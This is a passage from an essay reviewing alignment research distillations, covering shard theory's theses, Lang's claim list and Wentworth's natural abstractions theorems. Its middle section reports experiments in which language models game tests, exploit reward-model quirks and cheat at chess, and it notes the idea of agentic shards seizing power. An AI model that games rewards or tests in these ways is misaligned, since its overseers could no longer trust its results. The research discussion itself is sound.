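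The team then found eleven channels in the network (sets of internal values laid out like a map) that tracked where the cheese was. Editing these channels let them partly control the mouse. Copying in values from a maze with the cheese in another place drew the mouse towards that place, and changing a single value sometimes attracted it to a chosen part of the maze. They also recorded how the network's internal values differed with and without cheese. Subtracting that difference made the mouse largely ignore cheese it could see.

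This is the best evidence for thesis 1 that the shard theorists produced. The network had more than one goal, the situation affected which one prevailed, and the researchers could interfere with one of them directly. The result also matches the informal prediction about mazes that Turner had given Anthis. It was a fairly easy test, though, because Langosco and colleagues had already reported the tendency to move towards the corner. The team examined a finished network, so they did not see reinforcement forming the goals, and they found nothing that settled how bids might combine. They also did not compare architectures, which a test of thesis 6 would require.

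Turner was cautious about how much credit the theory deserved. He had some sense that it had led him to the facts faster, but said that a proper assessment would require going back to the predictions he had registered in advance.

By 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked on how goals arise in agents, had put Anthis's polite complaint more bluntly, writing that shard theory was neither a theory nor even a hypothesis. Ngo saw it as a new name for what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that networks are bundles of heuristics. For Ngo, the interesting question was how simple heuristics combine into subagents, and those into larger and more goal-directed ones, an idea Ngo traced to Marvin Minsky. Ngo thought shard theorists were so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored how rational agents might emerge from shards. After Byrnes's and Sotala's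 corrections, the rational-maximiser picture was also the only rival from which Chan's thesis 1 still clearly differed.

Turner was the person best placed to write the formal definition that Chan had put first among the proposals for future work, but he moved on without writing it. He said that he had more to write but had got stuck and burned out before getting past the "101-level content". Some people had told him that everybody already knew this, or that they had invented it themselves, when they did not seem to him to understand it. He felt he was failing to convey his intuitions. Theory had also come to seem less important to him when he had not yet confirmed by experiment that real systems develop several context-dependent goals. The maze work then tested for such goals.

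### Language models and reward, 2025 to 2026

Thesis 4 became easier to investigate once developers were training capable language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Such models can reason about how someone will score their work. In Turner's example, AlphaStar would have had to stumble on the glitch by chance, whereas a language model that has read about graders and their weaknesses can think of the exploit first and then try it.

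One critic of Turner argued that "Reward is not the optimization target" addressed the wrong kind of system. Turner had limited the post to simple algorithms that reinforce actions without planning ahead. The critic argued that language models learn from an enormous record of people planning, and that a sufficiently capable one can plan for reward even if the algorithm that trained it cannot. The critic conceded that an algorithm built to plan for reward may also produce a system that pursues something else. Another commenter replied that people can plan too, and would still refuse to leave their families for a machine that supplied pleasant experiences.

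An experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 showed that a model can form the kind of goal the critic described. They first trained a language model on documents describing a set of quirks that the reward models used in training supposedly favour, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other quirks in the set that training had never rewarded. Separately reinforced habits would not produce this behaviour, so the model seems to have learned something like "do what the reward model likes" and applied it to whatever it believed about reward models. But the researchers built this model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a goal.

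A 2025 experiment by Turner, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz supported Turner's side of the argument. They prompted a model to game its tests, threw away every answer in which it did so, and trained it on the honest answers that remained, with the prompt removed. The model became more inclined to game tests, because the honest answers still contained reasoning about the tests and training strengthened that reasoning too. Training on answers that a grader would mark as perfect can therefore reinforce unwanted behaviour, which is hard to predict from a rule that agents come to care about whatever training selects for.

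Researchers had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play chess and noughts and crosses against a computer, and found that the models cheated less when they had a workable alternative. That looks more like weighing options than like a reflex. But cheating does not by itself settle whether a model is pursuing the reward it received in training, because it may only be trying to win the game, as instructed.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers the most useful refinement of thesis 4. It reports early signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking but warns against defining the category too narrowly. An AI might want high reward on its current task, but related motivations are about as plausible or more so, and they carry different risks. On this evidence, Chan was right to expect capable systems to move towards goals close to reward, though training leaves open which of those goals they acquire,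 as Turner argued. Thesis 4's claim that reward is a poor model of what agents pursue now looks too strong for language models, but it remains a sensible warning against assuming that agents pursue only reward.

Theses 6 and 7 have had less attention, but the experiments Chan wanted are now under way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 different training pipelines, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features play a driving role in how the agents behave there. They began from the premise that researchers still lack a principled way to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its training history. Thesis 7 assumes that researchers can acquire this ability, which they still lacked three and a half years after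 Chan's post.

### Thesis 5 returns as a question

People still discussed Chan's list after most of the activity it described had ended. Some time after models that reason in written steps became common, the forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduced all nine theses and asked how well they had held up, now that people could read some of the models' reasoning.

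The main respondent assessed shard theory as a whole rather than point by point. They thought it described current language models fairly well, since these are not maximisers and do not treat reward as their target, but was a poor guide to future ones. A more intelligent system might form an accurate concept of reward and begin to pursue it, or might settle its internal conflicts and start maximising some other goal. The respondent thought the theory should be useful but had probably led to more mistakes than progress so far.

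The questioner was stuck on thesis 5. They had long argued against shard theory on the ground that a more agentic shard would eventually take control, and now found "agentic shards will seize power" listed as one of the theory's own claims. They asked whether shard theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage or still applied after the takeover. Two relevant answers had been given, but neither was in Chan's list. When a reader asked Chan nearly the same question in 2022, someone replied that the integrated agent is itself made of shards, so nothing separate replaces them. One of the theory's proponents, asked elsewhere whether shard-based agents end up as maximisers of a single utility function, agreed that many would but called this a mild claim, because the shards would have settled what the function contained.

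## Other distillations that end in critique, 2023 to 2026

On 13 January 2023, 25 days after Chan's post, Leon Lang published a second list of shard theory's claims, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Lang, who was in a training programme for alignment researchers, had noticed people asking whether they agreed with shard theory. Lang thought the question confused, because the theory was a set of related claims that people should judge separately. Lang knew of Chan's post but chose not to read it first, to give a more independent account. A claim that both writers found in the same scattered posts is less likely to be one writer's invention.

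### A second list for shard theory

The first six of Lang's ten claims do not mention shards. Lang put them first so that readers' opinions of shards would not affect their judgement of the rest. Lang's opinion appears directly below each claim, with a mark for agreement, tentative agreement or neither. The last column below gives the nearest of Chan's theses, though the matches are approximate.

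| Lang's claim in plain words | Lang's mark | Chan's nearest thesis |
|---|---|---|
| People learn most of their values during their lives. | Tentative agreement | 9 |
| Alignment researchers should study how people get their values. | Agreement | None |
| The whole course of training determines how an agent behaves, and pressure towards high reward does not. | Agreement | 4 and 6 |
| Rewards are tools for shaping agents, so the division into inner and outer alignment makes little sense. | Neither | 4 and 8 |
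| Reinforcement learning produces agents that act, not agents that try to satisfy an internal grader. | Neither | 4 |
| Advanced AI may not reason simply from desired outcomes to actions. | Neither | None |
| Shards are sets of computations that helped to obtain reward in the past. | Tentative agreement | 1 |
| Shards are inactive most of the time and influence decisions when active. | Neither | 1 |
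| Shards use a world model to pursue coherent plans together. | Neither | 2 and 3 |
| Late in training, shards may agree on a single utility function. | Neither | 5 |

This layout requires a separate verdict on each claim, whereas Chan judged theses 1 to 3 together. But Lang's scale has no mark for disagreement, and six claims got "neither". A reader has to check the text to learn whether Lang doubted a claim, lacked the knowledge to judge it or did not know what it meant. Lang did not know exactly what the claim about reasoning from outcomes was, and admitted to being too impatient to ask Turner or Pope.

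Lang also conceded that the entry defining shards was more a definition than a claim, and found it hard to get predictions from it. Credit assignment strengthens some useless actions along with the useful ones, and on Lang's definition these useless actions belong to no shard. An agent therefore contains shards and other things, and it is hard to say what observation would count against that.

Much of the theory appears on both lists, including its accounts of shards, how they bid for plans, reward, and how people form values, so Chan is unlikely to have invented these claims. The lists are not fully independent, though, because Turner had talked with Chan and commented on an early version of Lang's post. Their agreement may partly reflect Turner's version of the theory, which seems to have differed from Pope's in places.

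When Lang did read Chan's post, he listed what it added and recommended it even to people who had read his own. Most of the additions were explanations or differences of emphasis, such as the comparison with rival models and the stress on path dependence. Lang's list didn't include the claim that values depend little on architecture. Chan had named no post for that claim, so it was probably marginal, or perhaps something shard theorists mainly said in conversation. Its absence doesn't prove this, because Lang knowingly left several claims out of the main list.

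The lists also describe some parts of the theory differently. In Chan's thesis 5, strategic shards deprive the others of reinforcement, whereas in Lang's last claim, shards that understand one another agree to divide the future according to each one's chances of winning a fight.

Chan found no rule for combining bids, but Lang described one, in which each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. In Chan's toy model of thesis 5, the softmax instead determines which shard steers. Suppose a child can grab the juice, ask for it or leave it. The juice-shard scores these actions 2, 1.5 and 0, and the shard for pleasing adults scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. Under Lang's rule the totals are 2, 3 and 2, so the child asks about 58% of the time. If one shard steers and takes its highest-scoring action, the child never asks. These figures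 are illustrative, but an experiment could distinguish the two rules. Readers need both posts to see that there are two.

Lang's separate headings also made a mistake easy to find. A commenter explained that Turner objected to aligning an agent by making it care about the grader's marks themselves, and had not denied that an agent might use an internal grader to choose among plans. Lang accepted that he had misunderstood Turner, whose feedback on the early version had evidently not prevented the mistake.

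Three years later, a commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* called Lang's breakdown excellent and recommended it alongside Chan's.

### Nine claims about natural abstractions

Later in 2023 Chan and Lang joined Erik Jenner to write "Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques". The post covers the research agenda of Wentworth, who had called for distillers the year before. Jenner wrote most of the post and worked out its list of claims, while Chan and Lang each wrote a formal proof of one theorem. They checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft.

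In this agenda, an abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail but still supports predictions. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon drowns out the effects. Wentworth hypothesised that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn roughly the same summaries. If so, an AI would have recognisable concepts for many things people care about, which would make alignment easier.

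The three distillers thought people sometimes treated two hypotheses as one here. The Universality Hypothesis is that most minds learn and use similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is a proposed mathematical description of those abstractions. The distillers split each hypothesis into four subclaims and added a background claim, that the universe allows good summaries at all, for a total of nine claims.

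The subclaims about universality are that most minds use the same small set of abstractions, that this set is roughly discrete, that general-purpose minds can learn any abstraction in it, and that both people and machine-learning models use it. Discreteness is easy to overlook. One mind might track a gear's rotation speed, ω, and its temperature, T, while another tracks only ω^α·T^β. If the exponents α and β could vary smoothly, there would be endless slightly different abstractions, and two minds might never share one.

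The other subclaims start from the idea that natural abstractions depend on redundant information, which many parts of a system carry. For example, you can tell how fast a gear is turning from any patch of it, but a distant patch tells you nothing about the speed of a single atom. One proposed definition of redundant information is what survives when you repeatedly pick a variable at random and redraw its value given all the others. Information that survives many redraws must have been present in more than one variable. The remaining subclaims are that most information in the universe is not redundant in this way, and that locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons.

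Wentworth told the distillers that he was less confident in the formal definitions than in most of the other claims. Readers of Chan's nine theses learned much less about how firmly the shard theorists held each one.

### What the proofs added

Wentworth had published detailed proof sketches of two theorems about a year and a half earlier, and the distillers were the first to turn them into full proofs. The Telephone Theorem concerns information passing along a chain in which each link depends only on the one before. The amount of information about the start can never rise from one link to the next or fall below zero, so it levels off. Once it has nearly levelled off, a later link supports almost the same predictions about the start as an earlier one, so the best summary for making those predictions approaches a limit.

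For example, suppose a message consists of two random bits, and each link copies the first perfectly but flips the second with a probability of 10%. After 20 links, the second bit is right about 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and in the limit only the first bit survives. After three links, though, the second bit is still right about 76% of the time, which makes it useful, but the theorem describes only the limit.

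The other theorem generalises the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. Roughly, if a few numbers can summarise all the information a large, sparsely connected system carries about its parameters, most of the system's probability distribution must take a mathematically convenient form called the exponential family. Wentworth had hoped to use this to show that natural abstractions lead to such distributions. He told the distillers that his proof of the connection had failed and that he now saw an 80% chance that the whole statement was wrong. People who had read only his 2022 update, which mentioned a proof, would have been too optimistic.

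The results on redundant information did not get full proofs, and the distillers were unsure that one of the sketches could become one.

### The critique and Wentworth's reply

The distillers saved most of their opinions for the end, though they voiced some doubt about the Telephone Theorem earlier. They did not accept Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down" and listed five gaps.

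The theory measured how much information an abstraction contains but did not address how a mind encodes it. A cryptographic scrambling function can preserve all the information in a message yet make it practically impossible to read. Two minds could therefore hold the same information even if neither could use the other's version, but the hoped-for benefit to alignment depends on usable concepts.

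The definitions also depended on the choice of variables. If two particles always lie on the same side of a line, their positions share information. In the distillers' example, this redundancy disappears if one instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles.

The Telephone Theorem held only at infinite distance, but useful abstractions work at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, even though it doesn't matter to anyone in another galaxy.

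Several of the main claims also lacked theoretical support. Wentworth had said it was basically proven that the universe has simple summaries at large distances, but no theorem showed that the summaries were simple. Finally, the results on redundant information had no formal proofs.

On method, the distillers wanted more experiments, more engagement with existing research and more precision. A critic has to refute every possible meaning of an ambiguous claim, but one counterexample is enough to refute a formal claim, and people can then ask whether it can be repaired. For example, the same addition experiments could count for or against Chan's thesis 6, depending on what "qualitatively similar" meant. A commenter had also asked the shard theorists for clearer definitions, rather than hundreds of hours of theorems, and thought it a bad sign that someone outside the team had written the clearest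 summary of their claims.

The argument is sound, but a counterexample refutes only the statement it addresses. Wentworth's result about exponential families probably fails, but that does not refute the idea that different minds share abstractions. Someone still has to judge how much of that informal idea depends on the formal result.

Wentworth replied point by point. He fully agreed with the points about encoding and finite systems, and said he had been working on both. He largely accepted that theoretical support was missing, and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made the claim about simple summaries.

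He rejected the criticism about variables. He argued that because physical influences are local, the world strongly favours some ways of dividing it into variables, and that the remaining choices do not affect the abstractions. One of the distillers doubted this, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass, and because many small local changes of description can add up to a large one.

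Wentworth also disagreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The distillers had suggested that researchers who understand a network's inputs and circuits can work out what its internal values mean. Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a circuit, so if understanding inputs and circuits were enough, the problem would already be solved. The method had worked mainly on small, simple circuits, such as those for modular addition. One distiller agreed that the method was limited but was unsure how Wentworth's theory would help in practice.

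Wentworth's general defence was that he aimed to find the truth quickly, whereas academic incentives favour work that is easy to defend. He added formality only when he thought he had the right kind, and ran experiments (including some on small image-recognition networks) only when he would learn something from them. The distiller had some sympathy with this but thought more precision would also help find the truth.

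Later events favoured the distiller on one point. The distiller had expected most of the work on finite systems to lie ahead, while the informal sketches in Wentworth's posts made much of the theory look finished. Wentworth later wrote that the finite case had proved harder than he expected, and that the distiller's instincts were perhaps better.

### Finite systems in 2025

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell largely answered the criticism about finite systems. They considered two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden (latent) variables. A latent variable is "natural" if it accounts for all the dependence between the observed parts of the world and each part carries enough information to recover it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's variable translates into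 the other's.

The conditions can apply to as few as two parts of the world, with no infinite chain, and if the conditions hold approximately, so do the theorems. In the two-bit example, the perfectly copied bit is an approximate natural latent for the start of the chain and a later link. It leaves out about 0.2 bits of their shared information after three links and about 0.0001 bits after 20. A finite theory can therefore be used to measure how good an abstraction is at a given distance.

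The criticism about encoding still applies, because the guarantee is only that a translation exists in principle. The agents must also work out which words refer to which variables. *Natural Latents* gives only intuitive reasons to expect real minds to use natural latents, so the Universality Hypothesis remains unproven.

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's later account of his agenda, addresses the question with an example from physics. In a gas, chaos quickly wipes out almost all information about the particles' earlier motion except their total energy. Any mind that wants to predict the gas even a short time ahead therefore has reason to track its energy. This supports the subclaim about noise and chaos without requiring an infinite wait.

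### The cost of doing it well

Three researchers worked on the natural abstractions post, which required two formal proofs and the cooperation of the person under review. Shorter distillations also take a lot of work. Thomas Kwa reported that distilling one of Wentworth's posts took about three days, only two or three hours of which went into understanding the mathematics. It also took about two hours of Wentworth's time. Kwa still felt that the result used too many words to make a fairly obvious point, and thought distillers would do more good by working with writers who are harder to follow, or on ideas that researchers are too busy to write down.

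A later review of *Call For Distillers* described a wave of distillation projects since its publication. Some were great, but many were mediocre enough that the reviewer now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. Good distillation takes a lot of skill, but contests and training programmes had encouraged beginners to write distillations as a way to learn. This may help the beginners, but it makes good distillations harder for everyone else to find. The reviewer noted that Wentworth had asked for people to specialise in distillation, rather than for more posts.

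This is one reader's impression, and Lang is a partial counterexample. His shard theory post and his part of the natural abstractions post both came out of SERI MATS, a training programme the reviewer named. Wentworth nevertheless agreed with another critic that his call did not address the main obstacle to getting more good distillations.

### Agendas in a few lines

A much shorter format avoids most of this burden. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the field in brief entries that took about two hours each, and includes some 800 links. Its compilers say they specialise in almost none of the topics, and invite corrections. They want to help readers look things up, learn the standing criticisms and find someone who knows more.

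An entry typically includes a one- or two-sentence description, a "theory of change" (how the work is supposed to help), the people involved, an estimate of the number working full-time, links to critiques, and recent outputs. The entry on *Natural abstractions* gives an estimate of one to ten full-time workers and includes *Natural Latents* among the outputs. Its theory of change is to find the concepts inside an AI, then use them to inspect the system or redirect it towards what its users value. A newcomer can learn from this what the agenda is for, but can't work out which parts are in doubt, because the entry contains none of the nine subclaims.

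Arb Research's short entry on the common practice of adjusting models by training on their outputs presents the theory of change largely as a series of assumptions, including that deception without practice is hard and that models learn roughly human concepts. Soares had wanted a similar list of security assumptions from Chan. Each assumption can be criticised, but the entry links to those arguments rather than making them.

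The three longer pieces differ in how they separate claims from opinions and in the replies they drew:

| | Chan on shard theory | Lang on shard theory | Chan, Lang and Jenner on natural abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of claim and opinion | Verdicts in their own section, with a few opinions among the theses | Opinion and mark directly below each claim | Critique in a final section, with some doubts voiced earlier |
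| Contact with the agenda's authors | Several conversations with Turner | Turner's comments on an early version | A meeting with Wentworth, who also saw a draft |
| Formal content | A toy model in a footnote | An informal rule for combining bids | Full proofs of two theorems and sketches of other results |
| Replies | A prize, corrections from Byrnes and Sotala, and a long argument with Turner about reward | A few comments, one of which corrected the claim about graders | A point-by-point reply from Wentworth, with a further concession later |
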